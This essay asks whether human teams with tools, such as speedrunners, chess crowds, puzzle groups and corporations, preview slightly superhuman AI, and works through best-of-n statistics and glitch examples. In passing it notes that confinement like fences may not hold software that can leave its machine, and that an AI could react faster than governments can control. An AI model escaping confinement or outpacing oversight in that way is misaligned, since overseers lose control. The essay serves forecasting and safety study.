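# Human teams with tools as evidence about slightly superhuman AI

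## What is being compared, and what a forecaster hopes to learn

People who forecast AI often have to reason about systems that nobody has built yet, so they look for something similar that already exists. One candidate is a group of skilled people with good software. Such a group can break into a program, finish a video game or prove a theorem in a way that no member could have managed alone, and some writers treat its results as a preview of what an AI somewhat better than the best individual could do.

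Most of the examples come from three communities. Hobbyists make tool-assisted speedruns (TAS), which are the fastest possible playthroughs of video games. They build each run input by input in an emulator (software that imitates a games console) instead of playing it live. Security researchers look for exploits, which are ways to use a flaw in a system to make it do something its designers did not intend. Large groups of mathematicians work together on a single problem.

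Jay Bailey made the comparison most briefly, in a post of a few paragraphs on the web forum LessWrong. Bailey wrote that speedrunners break games in bizarre ways, and that their more convoluted glitches help people build an intuition for what strong optimization looks like, even when the optimizer is a fairly weak artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks). An optimizer here is anything that searches possible actions for those that score best on some goal. Speedrunners fit this definition unusually well because their goal is a number. One of the two videos Bailey recommended shows a tool-assisted run of Super Mario 64 whose maker programs the inputs frame by frame to press the A button as few times as possible.

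Bailey was writing for readers who accept the idea of AGI but confuse "bug-free" with secure. A bug-free program works in normal operation, but a secure one must also work when someone deliberately steers it into the few odd states where it might fail. Super Mario 64 works well enough for ordinary players but is badly insecure. One commenter objected that speedrunners rely on knowledge from outside the game, and another replied that learning programs have found glitches from inside games without it.

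Bailey's post also defines "slightly superhuman" as "a group of smart people achieving what no single human could". Taken literally, this makes the comparison true by definition, since groups set the level that they then illustrate. A more informative definition would call an AI slightly superhuman at a task if it does better than the best single person but a well-organised group of people with software could still match it. Whether such an AI would reach that level by the same means as the group, or on the same tasks, is then an empirical question.

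### How large a group, and with which tools

"A group" could mean four people or forty thousand. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed a notation that specifies both the number of people and the time they have. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. On a single task, a mildly superhuman system beats any one person but loses to some larger group that a real organisation could assemble. Ngo put superintelligence at one year and eight billion people. The time limit applies only to the humans, so the AI can take any amount of time.

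Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set an upper boundary in similar terms. In *From AGI to ASI*, they reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They place a system at expert level across many tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Mildly superhuman systems also belong in that range.

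The imaginary experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition have only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, they point out, people could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then giving it the task. A forecaster who compares AI with "people plus software" in 2026 faces a milder form of this problem, because the best software for a human team now includes AI. The comparison works only if the forecaster specifies the team's tools and excludes the kind of AI being assessed.

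### An earlier research agenda

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, set out the idea of learning about AI from groups more systematically in its 2016 research agenda, *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. Part of the agenda's case for the comparison is that people have long assembled groups that outperform individuals, and tried to control them, so the record of those attempts may hold lessons for AI. The agenda also lists ways in which groups gain their advantage, such as specialisation and members correcting one another's errors, and cites a handful of experiments in which groups mostly beat individuals.

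The agenda's everyday examples show how loosely people use the word "outperform". Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. This raises throughput (the work done per unit of time) but leaves latency (the time one piece of work takes) unchanged, because each patient's treatment lasts as long as before. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one doctor can, which is a gain in breadth. A trivia team gets more answers right on the same quiz than one player would. Only the trivia team is clearly better at one fixed task, which is the advantage the definition of "mildly superhuman" requires.

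AI Impacts also gave reasons to doubt the comparison. Methods of confining people, such as fences, may not work on software, which can leave the machine it runs on. Designers of organisations have fewer options than designers of AI, because they can't separate a person's mind into modules and recombine them. An AI may also run on procedures quite unlike those of a human brain. Organisations would then be only one kind of superhuman intelligence and a poor guide to the others.

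One of the agenda's open questions is whether there are tasks on which an AI could do much better than a single person but a large organisation could not. On any such task, a forecaster who used human teams as a stand-in for AI would underestimate what the AI could do.

### Which kinds of superiority a team can show

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms, a division that helps identify those tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. Bostrom's example, excerpted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a computer emulation of a human brain that could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times biological speed.

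A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that splits into parts. Companies show a weak version of this, and AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a firm that designs every part of a smartphone. Bostrom, though, kept the term for systems far more powerful than any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence means doing intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The same site illustrates the gap with the claim that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody has tested this claim, and it is quite uncertain.

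Human teams can show the collective kind of superintelligence, but not the speed kind. No number of programmers will write an operating system in a minute, because "speed does not parallelize", as *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, puts it. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who thinks ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. The ten people are using best-of-n, which means collecting n independent attempts and keeping the best one, and it helps most when the attempts differ a lot.

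Organisations can even seem slow compared with their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company did its collective thinking months earlier, when it planned staffing and procedures. Tool-assisted speedrunning hides this slowness. The maker can pause the game for as long as necessary to choose inputs, which the emulator then plays back at full speed. The character on the screen seems to have impossible reflexes, even though the maker worked no faster than usual.

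Quality superintelligence is the harder case. Arbital contrasts Boeing, which can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, with a Microsoft-sized company taking up Go in 2010, which could do little more than pick out its strongest player and would have lost to the world champion. The crowd also lost the chess game Kasparov versus the World. Different people can work on an aircraft's wings, engines and control systems, but a Go position can't be divided in any comparable way. So a team can produce something that no individual could have made, which from the outside resembles quality superintelligence, but only where the work can be divided into parts that individual people can handle. If an AI gains its advantage on work that can't be divided this way, the record of human teams will contain little advance sign of it.

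### Three things a forecaster might want to know

People use the comparison to support claims of quite different strength, and evidence that is ample for one claim may be useless for another.

The most modest lesson is an existence proof, which shows only that something is possible. A single case is enough, provided that someone has a checker, an easy and reliable test of whether an attempt succeeded. Examples include replaying a game, running an exploit, and verifying a proof by computer. If a replay shows Mario reaching the end of a level without a jump that everyone thought necessary, then the level can be finished that way. Doubts about how human minds differ from software hardly matter here, because the glitch works whoever finds it. An existence proof is enough to support Bailey's point about security. But a team's failure does not show that something is impossible, and its success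 does not show whether or when any particular AI will find the same trick.

Estimating how far above the best individual the system will be, and how quickly it will improve, requires more evidence. Striking anecdotes are bad evidence here because people pass them on for being striking. The forecaster needs a measured baseline for individuals, a count of failures as well as successes, and some account of the effort behind each result. One common form of data is the record curve, the series of best results on a fixed task over time or over successive improvements. *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* used such curves to study improvement, and suggests in its discussion that the calendar date predicts records poorly and that the total number of runs the community has made may be the variable that matters. If that is right, a forecaster can't convert a decade of progress by hobbyists into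 years of AI progress without knowing how many attempts the AI makes in a year.

The comparison needs the most support when it is used to predict behaviour, such as what an AI of this kind would pursue, what restraints it would accept and what mistakes it would make. The forecaster has to show that motives, internal workings and surroundings match, because two systems can reach the same score for different reasons. Arguments from corporations show how easily people skip this step. The video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes people who agree that corporations are misaligned superintelligences, meaning that their goals differ from humanity's, but who disagree about what follows, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that such systems need much tighter control, while others point to the wealth that corporations have helped to create. The analogy did not settle the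 disagreement and probably contributed little to either conclusion. AI Impacts' remark about fences is also relevant, because a restraint that works on people may fail on software for reasons unrelated to how capable either is.

An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you cannot find a better route to its goal than the one it takes. A commenter on the AI Impacts agenda gave a chess example. A grandmaster who sees a modern program make an odd move should conclude that the move is good and that the grandmaster has not understood it yet. Corporations do not warrant the same deference. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* notes that a company's error can persist because the outsiders who notice it cannot profit from correcting it.

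A reply on behalf of the agenda added that the property is relative to the observer, so an institution may have it with respect to some observers but not others. Speedrunning supports this. A casual viewer who sees Mario move backwards should assume that the detour saves time, but rival speedrunners, who go on to beat the record, should not.

### Why the question has changed

When AI Impacts published its agenda in 2016, nobody had a broadly capable AI to check it against. In 2023 Ngo still judged that existing systems matched experts given one second to think, and nearly matched experts given one minute. Ngo also expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at producing scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. Human teams were then about the only evidence forecasters had.

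By late 2026, AI exceeded individual experts in several fields. Genewein and colleagues list results from that year, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's systems also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the patches. Both results mainly demonstrate throughput. A third result on the list is notable for the difficulty of a single task. It is a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down in finite time, and it settled a long-open mathematical question.

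A forecaster can now test the comparison by checking what human teams would have led people to expect in mathematics or security against what AI did. Where AI has already done a task, a human team's success adds little evidence that the task is possible, but estimates of size and pace can be graded against the results. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps with little human direction, provide direct evidence about behaviour. That evidence should usually outweigh arguments from what people in groups do. Human teams are still useful as a stand-in on tasks where AI has not yet passed the best individual.

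An AI system may be one model working on one problem or a thousand copies working side by side, a complication for the test that the early discussions could mostly ignore. Genewein and colleagues are willing to count a collective of millions of instances as a single superintelligence, and Ngo's notation doesn't specify how many copies run or for how long. If a thousand agents outdo one researcher, each agent may be no better than that researcher. A human team is then a fairly close model of the whole, since both gain their advantage from parallel work. If a single copy outdoes the researcher, the resemblance is much weaker. A forecaster who records the human group's size and hours therefore also needs the number of AI copies, their running time and their cost.

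## Working out how far a team exceeds one person

A team's size and hours aren't enough to work out how much better its result should be than one person's, because that also depends on how the members combine their efforts. Doubling a team that processes tax returns roughly doubles its output, but a team looking for one good idea may find one only a few per cent better if it doubles in size.

### How teams gain

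Dividing up work raises throughput when people can do the parts at the same time. Robert Miles, in his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, gives the example of adding up a thousand numbers. Ten people can each take a hundred and finish almost ten times faster than one person. Other work has to be done in sequence. In a simulation that covers a thousand seconds, nobody can start on second 100 without the result of second 99. Most jobs mix the two kinds, and the sequential part soon limits how much adding people helps. If it makes up a tenth of the job, even an unlimited team can't finish more than ten times faster than one person.

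Miles compares a corporation to a computer disk sent by post. The disk carries a vast amount of data, but the first byte takes days to arrive, whereas a dial-up connection carries very little and starts at once. Miles thinks companies' slow reactions are a big part of why governments can control them. Software could handle a lot of work and also react quickly, so a forecaster who uses a team's output to estimate an AI's should not assume that the AI would react as slowly as the team.

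Specialisation mostly gives a team breadth. A rocket company employs one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics, so it covers more fields than anyone could alone, though in each field it is only as good as its specialist. That breadth can produce a better rocket. Suppose a design has four parts, and each of four engineers scores 130 on a different part and 100 on the rest. An engineer working alone averages about 108, while the four together average 130.

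Averaging improves estimates. AI Impacts cites a 1924 experiment in which Gordon asked people to judge an object's weight. The group averages were more accurate than the individual guesses, and larger groups did better. When people's errors are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of people, so averaging a hundred people's guesses cuts it to a tenth. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and it doesn't help with work that can't be averaged, such as designing a rocket.

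Members of a team also catch one another's mistakes, which makes long chains of reasoning more reliable. But none of these methods helps much when the task is to have one good idea that can't be split into parts. For that, a team can use best-of-n, in which everyone suggests an idea and the team keeps the best one.

### The best of n ideas

Miles built a simple model of best-of-n. The quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. In the model, everyone on the team is equally able, all the ideas are independent, and the team always recognises the best one.

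Miles ran the simulation a hundred million times and, in the video, puts the team's average result at 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These numbers are too low. They fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12, not 20. The correct ones come from a standard quantity in statistics, the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution. Call it m(n), measured in standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it as 0.564 for two draws and 2.508 for a hundred. For larger teams, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that holds up to a hundred million draws:

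m(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For a thousand people this comes to 3.24. Multiplying by 20 and adding 100 gives an expected best idea of 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. Miles's point about diminishing returns still holds after the correction, since the first hundred people raise the score by 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15.

The same formula also gives the size of team that would match a given AI. If the AI's average idea is 3 standard deviations above a person's (160 on this scale), a team of about 445 people should do equally well. If the AI is 5 standard deviations up, at 200, the team needs about two million. Many organisations could put 445 people on one problem, but probably none could put two million on it. On undivided work, then, human teams can stand in for AI only within a narrow range, and a modest further improvement takes the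 AI beyond it.

Miles left open what the model gives for all of humanity. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* computes a value of about 6.45 standard deviations for ten billion people, which would mean an idea scoring 229. That number should not be taken literally, because it depends entirely on the bell curve keeping its shape far beyond anything anyone has measured.

In this model, one person who made a hundred independent attempts would do as well as a hundred people making one each, but would take a hundred times as long. AI systems can also use best-of-n, improving their results by making more attempts and keeping the best. Comparing the best of a thousand AI attempts with a person's typical attempt partly measures the number of attempts, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same number.

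### Similar ideas and fallible judges

Miles says the model is too optimistic about real companies, because people tend to have similar ideas and may not recognise the best one. Both problems have simple corrections.

Similarity between team members reduces the gain from choosing the best of their ideas. Suppose the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of r, where 0 means the ideas are unrelated and 1 means they are always equally good. Each idea's quality is then the sum of a part the whole team shares and a part that belongs to the individual. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the individual part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r) times the original. Only the individual part differs between ideas, so the gain from choosing among them is also multiplied by √(1 − r).

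The other correction concerns the judge. A team keeps the idea that its judge rates highest, which may not be the best one. If ratings have a correlation of q with true quality among the competing ideas, then an idea that the judge rates 3 standard deviations above average is really, on average, only 3q standard deviations above it. The gain shrinks by q. With both corrections, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

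100 + 20 × m(n) × √(1 − r) × q

The table shows the effect when r and q are both one half. These values are only examples, since real ones vary from task to task.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Similar ideas (r = 0.5) | Fallible judge (q = 0.5) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 | 123 |
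| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 149 | 134 |

A thousand people with the fallible judge do about as well as twelve people with a perfect one. If their ideas are also similar, they do about as well as five. The corrections have an even larger effect on the number of people needed to match an AI, because each further gain in performance takes more people than the last. To match an AI that is 3 standard deviations above one person, a team with r = 0.5 needs about 51,000 members instead of 445. A judge with q = 0.8, which would be excellent for most human judgement, raises the number from 445 to about 6,500.

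Assuming a single value of q is itself generous, because judges are probably worst at assessing the ideas furthest from their experience. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a commentator thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake. Miles describes it as pretty much the move that won the game. He argues that a company of Go players would never have made it, because the people in charge would have rejected it even if somebody had suggested it. q may be zero or even negative for ideas like that one.

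This limit applies when people judge an idea by looking at it. If they can test it instead, they don't have to understand why it works. A checker brings q close to 1, and if it is also easy to run, the team can try thousands of strange ideas and keep whichever ones pass. Ease matters as much as reliability. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, as Miles points out, but that is an expensive way to assess a design, and finding the fault in the blueprints takes nearly the same skill as designing a good rocket. On a task that nobody can divide up, a checker that is easy to run is what lets a team become superhuman, and speedrunners, security researchers and mathematicians all have one.

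### Experiments with small groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) re-examined one of the best-known experiments, which Shaw ran in 1932. In a social psychology class, Shaw had 21 students work alone and the rest work in five groups of four. Everyone tried three puzzles. Two were about ferrying people across a river under rules such as never letting cannibals outnumber missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

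Three of the 21 individuals solved the first puzzle, none solved the second and two solved the third. Of the five groups, three solved the first, three the second and two the third. Shaw pooled the results, giving success rates of 53 per cent for groups and 8 per cent for individuals. Pooling makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it counts the same five groups three times, and two of those groups solved all three puzzles while another two solved none.

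A group of four also has four chances of containing someone who can solve the puzzle unaided. If an individual succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k people working separately succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula predicts that 46 per cent of groups would solve the first puzzle and 33 per cent the third. The actual figures were 60 and 40 per cent, and with only five groups, differences of that size could easily be chance. The results contradicted the formula only on the second puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did. Much of the groups' advantage in Shaw's experiment may therefore come from having more people attempt each puzzle, and little from discussion.

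Lorge and Solomon then considered puzzles that people solve in stages. Thirteen of the 21 individuals made a wrong first move, but no group did, presumably because each had at least one member who saw the right one. Their model assumes that a puzzle has s equally hard, independent stages and that a group passes a stage whenever any member can. If one person solves the whole puzzle with probability p, a group of k people solves it with probability [1 − (1 − p^(1/s))ᵏ]ˢ. With two stages, the formula fitted Shaw's data about as well as any alternative.

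This formula predicts very large gains for problems with many stages. If four people each have a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem alone, and the solution is a single leap, the group's chance is 19 per cent. If the solution takes ten steps, each person has a 74 per cent chance of getting any given step right. At least one of the four will almost always get it right, so the group's chance of solving the whole problem rises to 96 per cent. Lorge and Solomon thought that ten stages was far too many for Shaw's simple puzzles, but research problems often have more. The calculation assumes that the group recognises a correct step as soon as someone proposes it, so it too depends on a checker, here for every step. Shaw did find some error correction of this kind. On the two hardest problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than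 the proposer usually rejected them.

A later experiment compared groups with the best of the same number of individuals, which is the proper standard. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation, received the answer in letters, guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of as many people working alone. The experiment, which involved 760 students according to Scientific American, is much better evidence than Shaw's that discussion can add something beyond best-of-n. However, the groups also had their guesses checked perfectly on every trial, without having to do the checking themselves.

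Adding members didn't always help. In that experiment, groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs only matched two people working separately. Hoppe tested Lorge and Solomon's model on a complex puzzle and found that groups of three beat individuals, but pairs did not do so significantly and fell well short of the model's prediction. Hoppe took the pairs' result as a sign that the two members interfered with each other. In 1952, Taylor and Faust gave problems like those in Twenty Questions to individuals, pairs and groups of four. Pairs and fours both beat individuals, but fours did no better than pairs. Under the best-of-n model, the advantage over an average individual should have risen from 0.56 standard deviations for pairs to 1.03 for fours.

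Two more results on AI Impacts' list fit the idea that checking matters. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers can check each answer against the ones that cross it. In 2015 McHaney and colleagues studied lie detection, where people rarely learn whether they were right. Groups whose members had worked together before did better than newly formed groups, which earlier research had found to be no better than individuals. Neither experiment was designed to test the effect of a checker, so this evidence is only suggestive.

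In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley et al. (2010) tested whether some groups are better than others at everything. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. The first study had 40 groups of three, which worked for up to five hours, and the second had 152 groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first study a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15), the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19) and the members' average sensitivity to other people's feelings (0.26).

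Other researchers doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017) argued in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* that the evidence for it was insufficient, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended it in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Barlow reports in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that it did not reliably appear when groups worked online, where the task and the way people communicated mattered more than their intelligence. The factor ranks groups against one another and doesn't measure how far any group exceeds a person, so the outcome of this dispute matters less to a forecaster.

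### Kasparov versus the World

These experiments lasted hours and involved a handful of students. In a few chess games, teams of thousands played for several months against the best individual player in the world.

The most famous chess game between one player and a team began on June 21, 1999, when world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Kasparov moved every other day. The World Team then had until the next morning to vote on a reply, and the most popular move was played. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 50,000 voters. Some were very weak players. In one vote, 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves, according to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the world*. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but admitted that he had often been unsure who was ahead. He said he had put more effort into this game than into any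 other in his career, including those in his world championship matches.

The World Team lost to the best individual, so it doesn't meet the definition of mildly superhuman. But it played much better than its members' strength would suggest. One reason is that voting can filter out bad ideas as long as people make different mistakes. A commenter on Nielsen's essay pointed out that a typical position allows about thirty moves. If half of 5,000 voters choose at random and the other half split evenly between two sensible moves, each move gets about 83 random votes, and each sensible move gets another 1,250.

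Voting alone did not produce a strong team, though. Former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a World Team in an earlier game. Nielsen attributes the difference to organisation, and especially to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers. Krush read the public forum, corresponded with grandmasters and published a tree of possible moves and replies, so that people didn't waste time on lines someone had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move Krush recommended.

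*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) shows where some of the team's moves came from. Krush found the tenth move while looking at positions on a pocket set, and spent more than a week preparing it. It was a new idea, which Kasparov praised as an important contribution to chess, and it narrowly won the vote. Grandmaster Jonathan Speelman first proposed the fifteenth move. Before the sixteenth, grandmaster Alexander Khalifman wrote to Krush to correct an error in the analysis of a different move, and this led her to the move the team played. Khalifman won the official world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was still going on.

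It is unclear how much the crowd contributed. Kasparov thought his real opponent was Krush's management team. One of Nielsen's commenters, a strong player, gave the credit to Krush and Khalifman, and guessed Kasparov would be the underdog against any three good grandmasters who could analyse together for a day per move. Krush maintained that many other people's suggestions had mattered. On either account, a few experts did most of the analysis, with plenty of time and a shared record of it, so a forecaster who used 50,000 for n in the best-of-n formula would badly misjudge the team. Both sides also used chess programs, and Kasparov could read the World Team's public discussions.

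More recent games show that a larger crowd doesn't guarantee a better result. Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, beat about 70,000 players in 2024, as Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. A year later, 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. But Carlsen had also drawn a game of this kind in 2002, at the age of eleven. The 2025 crowd had five coaches, but so many players made the same mistake on the fifth move that the vote almost failed to filter it out. Thirty-five per cent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and the crowd avoided it by only 700 votes, TarjeiJS writes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

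### Whether corporations are superintelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, rejects some people's argument that corporations, the largest permanent teams, are already superintelligent. In Arbital's article on efficiency, he considers whether they are instrumentally efficient. An agent is instrumentally efficient if you can't improve on its route to its goal. If corporations were efficient relative to people in general, anyone who said that a company could earn 10 per cent more by doing something differently would almost certainly be wrong, but such people are often right. For example, a company's share price commonly jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Yudkowsky adds that if companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear power plant humans can imagine just by writing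 a good enough contract, which nobody expects to work.

The argument is convincing about corporations, but it sets a standard that a mildly superhuman AI would not meet either. By definition, a well-organised group can match such an AI, so the group will sometimes see a better move than the AI's. Even chess programs far stronger than any human were not fully efficient when Yudkowsky wrote, since their odd-looking moves were occasionally real mistakes. A forecaster should therefore expect a mildly superhuman AI to make some errors that experts can recognise, and should not assume that every strange action is brilliant.

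A commenter on the article made the related objection that efficiency may be enough to make an AI dangerous or valuable, but hardly anything of interest requires it, and a system can cause serious problems while being smarter than people in only some respects. The commenter also thought people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human. Yudkowsky replied that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that it separates real superintelligence from much weaker things that people are tempted to group with it. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing where AI may end up and the commenter was more interested in the systems that come first.

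Better organisation might take human groups further than any company has gone. A commenter on AISafety.info's article distinguishes minds that merely work in parallel from minds whose work is organised, and sees no reason why clever enough organisation couldn't produce deeper thought or even greater speed. The improvement from Karpov's opponents to Kasparov's gives some support to the claim about depth, as does the arithmetic of problems with many checkable steps. The claim about speed is much less plausible, because reorganising people can remove delays between them, but each step that has to follow another still takes as long as a person needs to do it.

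Some writers use the resemblance between companies and AI to dismiss concern about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears of a superintelligence pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences actually describe capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* accepts that companies and AI are both non-human optimizers and will be alike in some ways, but denies that this makes the fears absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think nobody will build one. Several readers replied that Chiang was making a point about capitalism, not assessing AI.

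AI Impacts defended the study of institutions on the narrower ground that an institution can come to outmatch the particular people who set it up. It hoped to find historical cases in which people tried to restrain an institution before it could outthink them. It agreed that existing corporations are little evidence of how dangerous a superintelligence could become, and that they are not efficient relative to better institutions, such as markets that pool the knowledge of many more people.

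## Judging the evidence from tool-assisted speedrunning

The makers of tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) can check most ideas in seconds, whereas a company can rarely tell for certain whether a plan was a good one. They try to finish a game in as few frames as possible. A frame is one of the roughly sixty still images a console draws each second, and anyone with the right emulator can replay a run and count its frames. Because checking is so quick and reliable, speedrunning should show what human teams with software can do when they are close to their best.

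### How people make a TAS

In the emulator, the maker chooses the inputs for each frame and can save the complete state of the console and return to it later. If Mario falls into a pit, the maker goes back to a saved state, changes the inputs and carries on. Speedrunners call this re-recording. The finished product is a file of inputs. Old consoles normally respond to the same inputs in the same way, so anyone who plays the file back gets the same run.

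Saved states let a player achieve precise play in far fewer attempts. Suppose a game has eight levels and a player has a one in ten chance of playing any given level perfectly. A live player has to play all eight perfectly in a row, which takes a hundred million attempts on average. An equally skilled player who can save after each perfect level needs about eighty attempts at single levels.

Makers also count their re-records, which roughly shows how many attempts a run took. *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (2026) lists 62,095 re-records for a run of 26,166 frames, more than two per frame. This count excludes earlier work by other people. Another player showed the main glitch in a short TAS in 2014, and serious research on it began in 2018.

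Other software displays the numbers in the console's memory, such as a character's exact speed or a position to a fraction of a pixel. Scripts, which speedrunners call bots, can try many combinations of inputs and keep the best, which is best-of-n with an almost perfect judge. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that people build TASes by hand and not with AI search. This is true of most routes as a whole, but bots often search short stretches.

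Speedrunners judge each other's finished runs. In *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, Karnofsky compares the process to scientific publishing. Speedrunners submit runs to an archive, which publishes them only if they replay correctly, beat the previous best and, usually, have no obvious improvements left.

Karnofsky's main example is the sixth run of Mega Man 2 on the archive, which took years of work and beat the fifth by 28.21 seconds. Its maker was stuck on one stage for about a year and on another for almost as long. The maker found a way to scroll the screen in one stage with three copies of an item, and a player called Bisqwit then wrote a bot that did it with two. Another player discovered that pressing left and then right on the first possible frame made certain flying enemies disappear. A third player offered to show the unfinished run to players in Japan who knew more about bots. One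 of those players solved a scrolling problem and saved 12 frames, a fifth of a second. About a week later, another found a version 112 frames faster.

People could test each of these discoveries separately and then add up the savings. This resembles Lorge and Solomon's model, where a group solves a long problem if each stage has at least one member who can solve it. The run was still far from the limit, since later runs have cut about another minute. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a team's best result, even after years of work, is the best possible one.

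### Half a button press

The A button makes Mario jump, so Super Mario 64 players who try to press it as little as possible have to find other ways to reach high places. Karnofsky mentions the most famous result, a video in which Mario collects a star with "0.5" A presses after building up speed for twelve hours.

The half press comes from how players count. A full press is pushing the button down, holding it and letting it go, and this star only requires holding it. The player can push A in an earlier level, where Mario has to jump anyway, and keep it held down into this one. The level counts as half a press when played by itself, but adds none to a run through the whole game.

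Mario uses the speed to reach places that he can't get to by walking or jumping. This works because the game handles his position in two different ways:

1. The game stores Mario's position as a number with a very large range. To check whether there is a floor beneath him, it converts that number into a 16-bit whole number, which has only 65,536 possible values. Larger numbers wrap around, like a car's mileage counter that returns to zero after 99,999.
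2. At a point exactly 65,536 units away from a floor, the check therefore finds the same floor. The empty space outside the level contains invisible copies of it that Mario can stand on. Players call them parallel universes.
3. The game moves Mario in four equal steps per frame and looks for a floor after each one. If it finds none, it stops him. All four steps have to end in a copy of the level, so he has to cover about 262,144 units in one frame. Running normally, he covers about 32.
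4. The game limits how fast Mario can run, but in a few spots his speed keeps increasing while he stays almost in the same place. The twelve hours are spent in one of them.
5. Once Mario is fast enough, the player steers him through the copies and back into the real level at a place he could not otherwise have reached.

None of these facts matters in ordinary play. The programmers had no reason to worry about a position 65,536 units away, because no one playing by hand would ever get there.

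### Running new code with a controller

Other glitches change the contents of the game's memory. Challenger's Prince of Persia run relies on a fairly simple one. When the player quits from the pause menu, the game runs for one more frame. If the prince is just about to enter another room, the game loads that room during the extra frame, while it is already shutting down, and draws pieces of rubble in the wrong place. If the prince is touching the misplaced rubble, the game writes a number to the wrong part of memory, such as over the current level number. The run skips fifteen levels this way in its first minute.

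Arbitrary code execution goes further and makes the console run instructions the player supplies. In 2026 Polygon reported that speedrunners had achieved it in the original Super Mario Bros., a game people had studied for forty years. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) traces the discovery to a crash in the sequel, The Lost Levels. A casual player had posted a clip of the crash online in March 2025, and according to GamesRadar, speedrunners didn't notice it for several weeks.

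They turned the crash into code execution in the sequel. A member of that project, threecreepio, then examined the original game, confident that the same thing was impossible there. The search concentrated on the Japanese disk version, which keeps its program in memory that the console can overwrite. In simplified form, the finished TAS works like this:

1. Mario enters the Minus World, a glitched underwater level. The disk version reads part of its own program there as a list of enemies, so the level contains several copies of Bowser, the main villain.
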